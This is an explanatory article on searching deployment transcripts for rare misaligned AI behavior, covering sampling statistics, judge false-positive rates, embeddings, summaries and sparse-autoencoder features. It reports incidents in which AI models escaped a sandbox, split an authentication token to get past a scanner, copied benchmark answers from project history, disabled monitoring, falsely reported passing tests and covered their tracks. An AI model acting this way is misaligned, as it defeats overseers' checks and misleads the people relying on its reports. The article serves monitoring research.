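# Finding rare atypical behaviors in large volumes of deployment transcripts

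## The task, the terms and an example corpus

Organizations that run AI systems usually keep records of what those systems do. A *transcript* is the full record of one interaction or one agent run. It contains the messages and, if the system is an agent (it takes steps by itself with software tools), every tool call and its result. An *action* is a single step in an agent's transcript, usually one tool call and its result. The *corpus* is the whole collection of transcripts to search. Deployed language models process billions of queries a day (Jones, Tong et al., *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025). People can read only a small fraction of the transcripts, and the behavior that matters may appear in only a few of them. The task is to decide which transcripts a person should read.

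Most of the reading happens inside the companies that hold the logs, and even their corpora cover only part of the traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study done at OpenAI, analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It used only conversations whose users allowed it, with identifying details removed, and excluded temporary chats, enterprise accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files. No method could therefore find a failure in that corpus that happens only when someone uploads a spreadsheet.

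Outside researchers rely on public transcripts and their own. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* uses 8,600 coding sessions from the public dataset SWE-chat and from its authors' own use of agents. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) uses transcripts that users post online. Only a small fraction of the incidents found this way were in the AI Incident Database, a public register of harms. Posted transcripts are also biased, because a user has to notice something odd before posting it.

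### Why tests before release miss some conduct

Tests miss rare failures partly because they are small, typically hundreds to thousands of queries. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of some failure on each query, a test of 1,000 queries will almost certainly miss it, while a billion queries will produce about a thousand cases. Jones and colleagues tried to forecast the risk at larger volumes by measuring how likely each test query was to draw out a given failure, then extrapolating from the highest probabilities. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the misuse cases. But the failure has to be defined in advance, so the method works for instructions on making chlorine gas but not for a failure that nobody has thought of.

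The content of tests is a separate problem. Developers write them by hand or pick prompts that have caused failures before, so the tests cover a narrow and deliberately skewed part of real use. Tests are also easy to recognize. Williams and colleagues asked a language model to judge whether full records came from evaluations or ordinary traffic. It labeled 98.9–100% of the records from every type of traditional test as evaluations, against 5.38% of real conversations, mostly because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions. This shows only that a model can tell the difference when asked. Unprompted recognition was less frequent, but still far more common in tests than in production. The model's own reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 1.2–26.8% of samples from alignment tests, against 0.018% in production.

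Another developer's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports a better result from a similar comparison. Beam mentioned testing about as often on test prompts as on deployment prompts, except in a test on jailbreaks (prompts meant to talk a model out of its rules). The report rightly cautions that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

Some misconduct may first arise during deployment. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that a model with largely benign motivations could develop dangerous ones when given, for example, an unusually ambitious real-world task, and that these motivations could then spread to other copies through shared files or the internet. This is more conjecture than measurement, though it has one precedent in the period when the chatbot Grok often called itself MechaHitler on X.

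Williams and colleagues address this by replaying real conversations, keeping the beginning and having the unreleased model write the next reply. This only partly closes the gap because, as they acknowledge, a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a replay of 1 million.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on July 20, 2026, describes failures that the company's existing pre-release tests had not captured. The failures appeared during limited, monitored internal use of a model that can work by itself for very long periods. The model had earlier disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry.

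One incident occurred while a model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the fewest steps. The model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the contest's instructions, which ask for a submission on the public code site GitHub. Its sandbox, a closed environment meant to block outside access, initially prevented the submission. The model took an hour to find a vulnerability in the sandbox and then posted publicly. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

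In another run, the model tried to fetch other systems' private solutions from the server that graded the task. A scanner blocked the attempt after detecting an authentication token. The model then split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them only at runtime. It said in both its comments to the user and its reasoning that it was doing this to get around the scanner. OpenAI concluded that each step can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the sequence as a whole. Someone searching transcripts one action at a time could likewise pass over every step of this run.

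OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, added a monitor that follows the whole run and can halt it, and gave users more visibility and control. It then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. Without giving counts, OpenAI reported that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. Afterward, it resumed limited access.

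The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, on the blog thezvi, praised the candor and the pause but objected that the model still tended to work around restrictions. He also complained that OpenAI did not explain why the old system had caught the incidents only after the fact, or how the new one would catch conduct that nobody anticipated. He seems right on the last point, because a test built from an incident finds similar incidents, and someone still has to find the new kinds.

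OpenAI has since widened its reporting. In September 2026, it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior. By December, its *How we measure alignment* (2026) listed monitoring during training and deployment alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits.

### Rare, atypical and misaligned

A behavior is rare when its *prevalence*, the share of transcripts in the corpus that contain it, is low. It is atypical when it differs from most of the corpus, whether or not it does harm. It is misaligned when it goes against what the system's developers or users intended or permitted. These properties are easy to confuse, but each can occur without the other two.

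Suppose that in three transcripts out of a million, an agent changes "grey" to "gray" in a settings file, as the user asked. This edit is very rare, but it resembles many other small edits. Suppose also that one customer runs 30,000 sessions converting old knitting patterns into Braille. These sessions are unlike nearly everything else in the corpus, but they make up 3% of it, so they are not rare, and the agent is working as intended.

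Misconduct can be common and look ordinary, as it did in Commit0, a benchmark that asks coding agents to rewrite code its makers have removed from a software project. The project's stored history still contained the original code, and some agents found and copied it. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026, *Hodoscope*) discovered and reported the flaw. After the maintainers fixed it, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, so most of its apparent success had come from copying. Because copying was normal among its successful runs, a method that looks for isolated items in those runs would have no basis for flagging it.

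The rate of real misconduct also varies widely. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe cases of agents weakening the monitoring or review of their work in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes early versions of the model covering their tracks after breaking rules in fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing. Often no figure is available. In a risk report on the same model, for example, Anthropic wrote only that active obfuscation happened "in rare cases", which is too vague to show how many transcripts one would have to search.

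### Behavior with and without a name

It also matters whether anyone has already described the behavior. Zhong and colleagues use the term supervised monitoring for checking for known failures with written rules or instructions to a language model. In unsupervised monitoring, the search starts without a description, and a person judges what it finds.

Zhong and colleagues take their example from SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, where some agents ran the command "git log" and found the correct repair in the project's history. When shown one such action, the model Claude Opus 4.6 judged it a routine investigative step. It recognized the problem after they gave it the report describing the exploit. They argue that nobody can count on a model to catch a category of problem it has not been told about, though they do not claim that language models will stay this unreliable. One action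 is also thin evidence about judges in general.

However, Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had reasoning models look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened, and then work out whether the assistant had caused it. The models had no list of failures to look for. Conversations with such a decline were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's published rules for its models. In one, the assistant promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and kept the user waiting for hours. The approach depends on the user's reaction, which is missing when an agent works unattended.

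A behavior can move from one side of this line to the other. OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 used its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, and named this "calculator hacking". Once the behavior had a name and a description, Williams and colleagues could have a language model count it. Predicting its rate was harder, and their replay of old conversations gave 1.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4 when the rate in production was 35.2. They trace the error mainly to differences between the replay environment and the real one.

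### Embedding, kernel, density and cluster

Several of the search methods compare transcripts using embeddings. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts with similar content lie close together. Zhong and colleagues used lists of 3,072 numbers, but this example uses two. Say that "ran the unit tests, all passed" becomes (1, 1), "the test suite finished without failures" becomes (1, 2), and "uploaded the archive to an outside server" becomes (4, 5). The two sentences about tests are a distance of 1 apart, and the sentence about the upload is 5 from the first of them.

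A *kernel* is a function that turns such a distance into a similarity score, high for close items and near zero for distant ones. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k = exp(−d² / 2h²),

where d is the distance and h is a width that the analyst sets. With h = 1, the two test sentences score 0.61 and the first test sentence and the upload score about 0.000004. With h = 5 that second score rises to 0.61 as well, so the choice of width decides what counts as close.

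*Density* measures how crowded a place is. One simple version averages the kernel scores between that place and every item in the corpus. With h = 1, the density at the first test sentence is 0.54. The density at the upload is 0.33, and nearly all of that comes from the upload's similarity to itself. A *cluster* is a group of items that an algorithm puts together because they are similar. Here the two test sentences would form a cluster, and the upload would not be grouped with them.

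If an agent never ran the tests but writes "ran the unit tests, all passed", its report is also at exactly (1, 1). If the embedding covers only that sentence, no calculation on it can distinguish the false report from the honest one.

### The methods and the example corpus

Random sampling turns up each behavior roughly in proportion to its prevalence. Prototype and criticism selection picks items that represent many others (*prototypes*), then items from regions that the prototypes represent poorly (*criticisms*). Outlier detection gives every item an *outlier score* for how isolated it is, and a person reads the highest-scoring items first. Clustering with privacy-preserving aggregation groups similar transcripts and shows only clusters that meet an *aggregation threshold*, a minimum number of accounts or conversations. Comparison between groups looks for a *density difference*, a region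 of behavior that is more common in one group of transcripts than in others. Screening by language models uses a *judge*, a model instructed to read each transcript and score or label it.

An invented corpus lets us try all of these on the same cases. It has 1,000,000 transcripts from a coding and office agent, with three kinds of misaligned behavior among them.

| Behavior | What the agent does | Transcripts | Prevalence | Where it occurs |
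|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reports tests as passed that it never ran | 2,000 | 0.2% (1 in 500) | Many different tasks |
| B | Switches off a logging setting after a failure | 40 | 0.004% (1 in 25,000) | 15 accounts |
| C | Sends data to an outside address unasked | 1 | 0.0001% (1 in 1,000,000) | A single transcript |

The numbers are made up, but real models have behaved in similar ways. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* classifies behavior A, claiming that tests pass when the transcript contains no test run, as overselling. Its monitor evasion category covers behavior B and includes agents that reasoned that they should not disable tests and then quietly did so. Behavior C resembles an episode in the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* in which the model broke out of a restricted environment, told the researcher as requested, and then posted details of its exploit on several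 obscure but public websites without being asked.

Suppose the *review budget*, the number of transcripts that people can read, is 500, and 50 of the 500 transcripts a method surfaces contain behavior A. *Precision*, the share of surfaced transcripts that are true cases, is 50/500, or 10%. *Recall*, the share of all true cases that the method surfaces within the budget, is 50/2,000, or 2.5%. If the first true case is eighth on the list, the *rank to first hit* is 8. Behavior C has only one true case, so its recall can only be 0 or 100%. In a real corpus, nobody knows how many true cases there are, so testers can't calculate recall directly. They can instead add *planted transcripts*, which contain known misconduct, and count how many the method surfaces.

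## How many transcripts must be read to find a rare behavior

Random sampling is the baseline for every other method. It needs no description of the behavior, and simple arithmetic gives its chance of success. If a behavior has prevalence p, one randomly chosen transcript misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent choices all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one case is therefore

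1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For behavior A, falsely reporting that tests passed, p is 0.002, so 1,000 transcripts have about an 86% chance (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰) of including at least one case. The chance is 4% for behavior B, disabling logging, and 0.1% for the single case of behavior C.

The formula assumes the same transcript can be drawn more than once, which a real reader would avoid. This matters once the sample is a noticeable part of the corpus. For a 95% chance of finding B, the formula gives about 75,000 reads, while reading without repeats takes about 72,000. For C, a 95% chance requires reading 95% of the corpus.

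| Behavior | Chance of a case in 500 reads | Chance of a case in 1,000 reads | Reads for a 95% chance | Average rank to first hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 63% | 86% | 1,500 | 500 |
| B | 2% | 4% | 72,000 | 24,400 |
| C | 0.05% | 0.1% | 950,000 | 500,000 |

Reading 72,000 transcripts at five minutes each would take one person about three years of full-time work. The figures in the table also hold only if the reader recognizes every case on sight, which is optimistic when a case may be one changed setting in a long agent run.

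### What a clean sample rules out

If someone reads n transcripts and finds no case of a behavior, its prevalence is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three. If the prevalence is p, the probability of finding no case is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05, the usual cutoff for a surprising result, and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients.

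Reading 1,000 transcripts without finding the behavior thus puts its prevalence below 0.3%. The example corpus could still contain up to 3,000 cases, which is more than behavior A has. Lowering the bound to behavior B's prevalence requires reading 75,000 transcripts without finding a case.

The bound means only that a prevalence of 3/n or more would produce a sample with no cases at most one time in twenty, so it should not be read as an estimate of the prevalence. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such bounds in later calculations to be conservative can backfire. For example, a team that finds no cases in 3,000 transcripts and enters 0.1% in its staffing plan will prepare for 1,000 cases per million transcripts, when there may be none. The paper recommends starting with an explicit statement of what is already known and carrying the full range of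 uncertainty into later calculations.

The bound also depends on how reliably readers recognize the behavior. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking of any "zero events" result how thorough the detection was, how many patients the study followed, and for how long. If a reader recognizes only half of the cases, 1,000 reads give the same bound as 500 perfect ones, and the bound doubles to 0.6%. The bound is also looser for any subset of the corpus. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* applies the rule to age and gender groups in drug trials, and it can be applied to types of task in the same way. If 60 of 3,000 clean transcripts are database migrations, the bound for migrations is 5%, fifty times the bound for the whole corpus.

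Williams and colleagues made a claim of this kind about GPT-5.4, after an automated audit of about 700,000 items of ChatGPT traffic found no types of misalignment that weren't already on their list. The rule of three would put the bound at about 1 in 230,000. They set a looser one, about 1 in 35,000, because they counted on the audit to notice a new type only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new types. Behavior B, at 1 in 25,000, is just common enough for such an audit to rule out, but C is far too rare. The looser bound still assumes that the audit never misses a type that appears ten or more times. The evidence for that is one retrospective success, with calculator hacking, which was relatively common.

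### False flags and the base rate

Nobody will read 72,000 transcripts to find B, so the obvious alternative is to have a judge read all one million and pass on the suspicious ones. Suppose the judge catches 90% of the cases and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It returns 36 of the 40 true cases, along with about 10,000 false flags. Because the base rate is so low, with about 25,000 ordinary transcripts for every case of B, even a small error rate on the ordinary ones produces far more flags than there are cases to find.

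| Share of B cases caught | Share of ordinary transcripts flagged | True cases flagged | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 36 | 10,000 | 0.36% |
| 100% | 1% | 40 | 10,000 | 0.40% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 36 | 100 | 26% |
| 50% | 0.01% | 20 | 100 | 17% |

Making the judge perfect at catching B barely helps. Cutting its false flags by a factor of 100 shrinks the pile of flagged transcripts to about 136, which fits within a review budget of 500. With that lower false-flag rate, even a judge that misses half the cases is more useful than one that catches them all at the original rate. Axelsson argues in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate also limits software that watches computer networks for break-ins.

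The pile of 10,000 is not worthless, though. Someone who reads 500 of its flags at random will meet about two true cases on average, and at least one with probability 84%, against 2% for 500 random reads of the corpus. That may be enough to learn that B exists. It is nowhere near enough to find the 15 affected accounts, and a reviewer who has to clear about 280 flags per true case may well stop paying attention. (Nor does the number of flags reveal B's prevalence, since estimating that requires reading some unflagged transcripts too.)

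A low false-flag rate is also hard to demonstrate. *The First Positive* gives the example of a medical test for a condition that affects 1 person in 250,000. If the test produces no false positives in 13,000 people, its precision appears to be 100%. But if its actual false-positive rate is 1 in 13,000, its precision is 4.9%. Catching 90% of true cases instead of 100% lowers that only to 4.5%. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a judge wrongly flags fewer than 0.01% of ordinary transcripts requires running it on 30,000 transcripts known to be ordinary and getting no flags.

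### Comparing search methods

Most of the methods in later sections rank transcripts instead of giving a yes or no, so comparing them requires measures of how many true cases they place near the top. The most direct is recall after a fixed number of transcripts read, here 500, which is the share of all true cases found in those 500. Random sampling has a recall of 0.05% for any behavior. Precision is the share of the same 500 transcripts that are true cases. Hits in the first k is the number of true cases among the first k transcripts, where k is often much smaller than 500, such as 20 or 50. Rank to first hit is the position of the first true case, which measures how soon a reader learns that the behavior exists.

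These measures can rank two methods differently. Suppose there are 40 cases of B. One method places its first case third and its next at position 5,000, while another places its first at position 200 and has found 30 by position 500. The first method finds a case sooner, but its recall at 500 is 2.5%, against 75% for the second. The first is better for discovering an unknown behavior, provided the reader recognizes it from one example, while the second is better for finding everyone affected by a known behavior, which depends on recall.

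A more familiar measure is the area under the ROC curve. The curve plots the share of true cases caught against the share of ordinary transcripts wrongly flagged, at every cutoff. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary transcript, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose that a method scores all 40 cases of B higher than 99% of the ordinary transcripts. The area is 0.99, which most people would call excellent. But the other 1%, about 10,000 ordinary transcripts, all rank above the first case, so recall and precision at 500 are both zero. If only 100 ordinary transcripts outrank the cases, the area is 0.9999 and a reader finds all 40 cases within 140 reads. A difference of less than 0.01 in area can therefore decide whether the first 500 reads turn up every case or none. Saito and Rehmsmeier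 (2015) warn of this problem in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, for any data in which one class greatly outnumbers the other. Plotting precision against recall reveals the problem, because precision in the 0.99 example never rises above 0.4%.

### Forecasting rare behavior from small tests

The calculations so far assume a known prevalence. Jones and colleagues instead base their forecasts on each test query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the query produces the failure. This probability can be small but nonzero, so a test with no failures still gives information about how close the model came to failing.

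The Gumbel-tail method turns each test query's failure probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and takes the ten highest-scoring queries. It fits a straight line between their scores and the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher, then extends the line to estimate the score that one query in 100,000 should reach. Along this line, −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. If −ln p is 8 for the one-in-100 query (p = 0.03%) and 4 for the one-in-1,000 query (1.8%), it would be 2 for the one-in-10,000 query (14%) and 1 for the one-in-100,000 query (37%). In this example, the worst of 1,000 test queries has a 1.8% chance of failure, and the method forecasts that the worst of 100,000 would have a 37% chance. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, and the method is named after the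 Gumbel distribution in that theory.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasting method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time across all test sizes. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet system prompts for many kinds of job, with multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. From tests in which no prompt had tipped the model toward the misaligned answer, they forecast how often a prompt would do so. The average error was about a factor of 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the bell-curve method. They acknowledge that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does on more open-ended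 prompts.

Most of the misuse tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword because this took little compute, so other wordings of the same instructions did not count. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a harmful answer in any wording. They alter a model's internal activity to make it less safe, sample its answers, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's weights. They also found that harmless-looking rewording can greatly change the risk. For one request about spreading xenophobia, it raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. A test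 set with only one wording of each request may therefore be a poor guide to the risk from the requests users will send.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, identify two assumptions behind the Gumbel-tail forecast. The line must stay straight far beyond the test data, and the test must include the kinds of query that will be riskiest in deployment. The second assumption usually fails in a case they built, where a model had to keep a password secret and 0.32% of the prompts were specially optimized attacks. By the formula at the start of this section, a test of 44 prompts has a 13% chance of including such an attack, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance. When the test includes no attack, the line describes only the milder prompts and the forecast is too low. The forecast was also too low for all eleven models they tested on toxic prompts from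 WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Their remedy is to train the model until the forecast becomes accurate, which cut the squared error in the password game by a factor of about 60. Someone who has only the logs can't use this remedy, because it requires retraining the model.

It is also hard to tell from a small test whether the line will stay straight. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, measured how slowly the frequency of toxic answers falls off at the extreme. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's input seemed to change this rate markedly, and the result passed a standard test of fit. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was about 30 times smaller.

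For less extreme behaviors, replaying real conversations gives a rate directly. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, though the method is not expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared replay with simply assuming that each kind of misbehavior would stay as common as it was in the previous model. Replay was closer in 11 of 20 categories and no better on average. It did better on large changes, which developers most need to know about. Where rates had changed by at least half, replay was closer in 8 of 11 categories.

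A forecast can show that 500 transcripts are far too few to find some behavior, but it does not identify which transcripts to read. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability seen so far during deployment as a warning that a known failure is getting close.

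## Turning transcripts into data that can be compared

Random sampling works on transcripts as they are. Most other methods compare items with one another, so someone first has to decide what counts as an item and how to represent it. These decisions limit what any later method can find.

The first decision is which records to keep. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) removed empty and incomplete runs before analyzing agents' attempts at cybersecurity exercises. This filter makes sense for measuring agents' performance but is risky in a search for misconduct. If an agent switches off logging and the run then crashes, the filter deletes a case of behavior B.

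### Transcript, turn or action

The unit of comparison can be a whole transcript, one turn (a user's message and the reply) or one action. Suppose a run has 50 actions and one of them switches off logging. If the run's embedding is roughly the average of its actions, that action barely changes the embedding. With the coordinates used earlier, 49 actions at (1, 1) and one at (4, 5) average to (1.06, 1.08). The run is then only 0.1 away from a completely ordinary one, although the odd action is 5 away from the others. Real embedding models do not take a plain average, but a brief event in a long text probably still has little effect on the embedding.

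Zhong and colleagues therefore use single actions in Hodoscope, their tool for finding unusual agent behavior. If every transcript in the example corpus has 50 actions, the 40 cases of B become 40 actions among 50 million. Summarizing and embedding 11,855 actions cost them about $35. At that rate, the whole corpus would cost about $150,000.

A single action viewed alone also lacks the context that makes some conduct wrong, such as the missing test run in behavior A. Whether an upload is behavior C depends on the user's request, which may have come 40 steps earlier.

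Other conduct becomes visible only across many transcripts. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user could be testing the site or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers. Their system, built at Anthropic, summarizes each interaction and then summarizes the summaries, usually for one user at a time. In the example corpus, affected accounts have two or three cases of B on average, and grouping by user would bring those cases together.

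### Why odd conduct can look ordinary

Embeddings tend to place transcripts about the same subject close together, whatever the agent did in them. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (Freyaldenhoven, 2026) gives a theoretical reason: if documents are mixtures of topics, a cluster of embeddings is a set of documents with similar mixtures. Real transcripts don't fit this model neatly, but experiments show the same tendency.

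In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) clustered 1,000 worked solutions to school math problems. Ordinary embeddings grouped the solutions by whether the problem was about time and speed, money, or counting objects. The researchers then instructed a different embedding model, one that accepts instructions, to represent the style of step-by-step reasoning, but it produced much the same groups.

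Suppose an agent is repairing a website built with Django, a common programming toolkit. A command fails, and the agent switches off logging before it continues. A summarizer instructed to state the task may write "fix a Django bug". The embedding of that summary lies among those of thousands of ordinary Django repairs, so the transcript looks typical. Another case of B, from a payroll spreadsheet, lies among other payroll spreadsheets, far from the first case.

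If the instruction is to say what the agent did and why, both summaries may read "switched off logging after a failure". The 40 cases then lie close together and away from the routine repairs, so a clustering or outlier method may find them. Transcripts where the user asked to turn logging off may lie nearby, so a person still has to read some of the transcripts.

Searching for keywords is cheaper but easily misses cases. Dubois and colleagues searched for refusals using "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but when they read transcripts themselves, they found clear refusals with no obvious keyword.

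### Hodoscope's two-line summaries

Hodoscope gives a language model one of the agent's actions and the resulting output, and the model writes two lines of about ten words each. The first line describes what the agent did, and the second starts with "For" and gives the likely motive.

The prompt tells the model to leave out the names of libraries, files and functions, and not to repeat the contents of the output. Zhong and colleagues found that rare nouns from the output dominate the embedding and create false clusters. The model should use the output only to work out what the agent was trying to do and whether it succeeded, and it must describe a failed action as a failure.

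One of the prompt's examples is a command that displays 21 lines of a Django file. The good summary is "Read a range of lines from a source file", followed by "For inspecting surrounding logic". The summary "Displayed registry code around cache clearing" is bad because it describes the file's contents. A good summary of the same command in a physics package would be nearly the same as the one for Django.

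Zhong and colleagues tuned the prompt on 19 actions and their outputs, including similar actions from different projects. They revised the wording until summaries of similar actions had similar embeddings and summaries of different actions did not. None of the 19 actions involved cheating, so the prompt was not tuned to detect it.

They then tested the method without summaries, embedding the raw text of each action instead. In a separate test, they replaced the summarizer and the embedding model with cheaper ones from 2024, GPT-4o-mini and text-embedding-3-large. The table shows the mean rank to first hit over ten runs, each using a random half of the actions. Commit0 and SWE-bench are the coding benchmarks described earlier, and iQuest is a coding model that could read the correct repairs in a project's history. ImpossibleBench sets tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating.

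| Data | Full method | Without summaries | Cheaper 2024 models | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iQuest/SWE-bench | 3 | 31 | 4 | 29 |
| Commit0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 8 | 2 | 91 |

Without summaries, the method did no better than random order on the iQuest data. The differences on Commit0 and ImpossibleBench are small, and the results without summaries varied a lot between runs (standard deviations of 3 and 7, respectively). Hodoscope still compared groups of transcripts when it used the raw text, which probably explains why it did far better than random on ImpossibleBench.

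Given the same prompt, the cheaper models did about as well as the newer ones, so for this kind of search the instruction to the summarizer seems to matter more than using the best model. But all the misconduct in these tests was cheating on coding tasks, and the result may not carry over to subtler behavior.

### What a summary leaves out

If the summarizer omits a detail, no later step that works from the summaries can recover it. Hodoscope keeps the raw action, which a reviewer can open with a click, but the summary determines whether the reviewer is likely to do so.

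The instruction to generalize makes a summarizer more likely to omit specific names, such as the outside address in behavior C. The summary could then read "Uploaded a file to a server / For sharing results", which would fit an ordinary upload equally well. Behavior B could become "Edited a configuration file / For resolving an error". The second line of each summary is also a guess about motive, and an innocent guess makes the action look more ordinary.

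Sumers and colleagues describe a system that instead summarizes the user's intent and any real-world outcomes, reducing up to hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) to a few hundred. These summaries are better suited to catching users who misuse the model than to catching a model that does something the user never asked for, because a small unrequested change may not seem important to either the intent or the outcomes.

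Anthropic staff compared such summaries with the original records and judged 96% accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the use was harmful. This check on typical summaries is little help in estimating how many of the 40 cases of B in the example corpus could still be found from their summaries. A single changed setting in a long run is easy to leave out, so omissions are unlikely to be spread evenly over the corpus. If they were, the 2% of incomplete summaries would hide only about one case of B.

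One remedy is to write several summaries of each transcript, each answering a different question. For behavior A, a useful question would be which of the agent's claims the record doesn't support. This takes more compute, and someone has to think of the questions first, so the method helps least with behavior that nobody has imagined.

### Features from inside a language model

Another way to represent a text is to have a language model read it and record the long list of internal numbers the model produces at each token. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, translates each list into a much longer one in which nearly all the entries are zero. Each entry, called a feature, tends to be active for one recognizable property, such as informal slang or a repetitive loop. Another language model labels each feature by comparing phrases that activate it with phrases that do not.

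Jiang and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B as the reader, with an autoencoder of 65,536 features. For each text, they kept each feature's highest value across all tokens, because an average would dilute a property that appears only once. The reader does not have to be the model that wrote the text, so the method also works on transcripts from closed models.

Clustering the math solutions using only features related to reasoning grouped them by how they were written. One group used words like "first" and "then", and another linked its steps with "so" and "since". In a search for a model stuck in a repetitive loop, ordinary embeddings returned texts about loops and memory problems, while the features returned texts that actually repeated themselves.

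Jiang and colleagues also compared features with ordinary embeddings on six collections of 10,000 texts. The embeddings were of example phrases that a language model wrote for each search. A language model also judged which texts had each property. The measure was average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when texts with the property rank nearer the top. Features scored higher than embeddings on chatbot responses (0.42 against 0.37) and reasoning records (0.41 against 0.33), but lower on users' prompts (0.36 against 0.41). Combining the two rankings scored higher than either method alone on five of the six collections.

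The test most like a search for rare behavior used ten artificial texts with odd combinations of properties, such as Croatian with many emojis, hidden among 990 ordinary texts. The autoencoder's features recovered the combinations, while a language model given the whole collection found them only for some orderings of the texts. But a smaller autoencoder, with about 16,000 features, recovered none of the combinations, probably because it often lacked the relevant features. For example, it had no feature labeled as Croatian.

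A missing feature is therefore as damaging as a detail missing from a summary. This is especially concerning when looking for misconduct, because Goodfire, which trained the larger autoencoder, had removed many features related to harmful content. The software also accepted only 2,048 tokens at a time, too few for a long agent run. When Jiang and colleagues tried to group tweets by sentiment or emotion, the groups didn't match the known labels, whether they used features or ordinary embeddings.

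In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied both features and summaries to agents learning to play the strategy game Diplomacy. They cut long games into overlapping pieces of 1,024 tokens. The features revealed local habits that the summaries largely missed, including a Napoleon-like persona and the use of ultimatums. The summaries were better at showing strategy over a whole game, such as alliances against Germany.

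They then tested whether each finding helped a language model tell which of two short excerpts came from later in training. Of the findings based on groups of related features, 90% helped significantly, compared with 45% of those based on single features and 21% of those from summaries. The test favored feature findings, because a 250-token excerpt can show a persona but rarely a strategy. But three developers of the game environment rated the summary findings slightly more helpful. When 32 volunteers tried the excerpt task, 7 of 12 feature findings and 1 of 6 summary findings improved their accuracy.

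This is good evidence for using features alongside summaries. Neither study measured how many transcripts a person must read to find a rare case of misconduct, so we do not yet know whether features would work better than Hodoscope's summaries for that task.

### Duplicates and two-dimensional maps

Removing duplicates saves money and stops one customer's 30,000 Braille sessions from dominating the results. But it can also delete the evidence when the misconduct is repetition. The Diplomacy agents received a small reward for each message, and one learned to send the same message repeatedly. It also began to write duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. Yan and colleagues found this through two features and confirmed it by matching the text.

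Summarizing transcripts by behavior is meant to produce more duplicates. If all 40 cases of B get the summary "switched off logging after a failure", removing identical summaries reduces the cluster to one item. It is safer to merge the copies and record how many there were.

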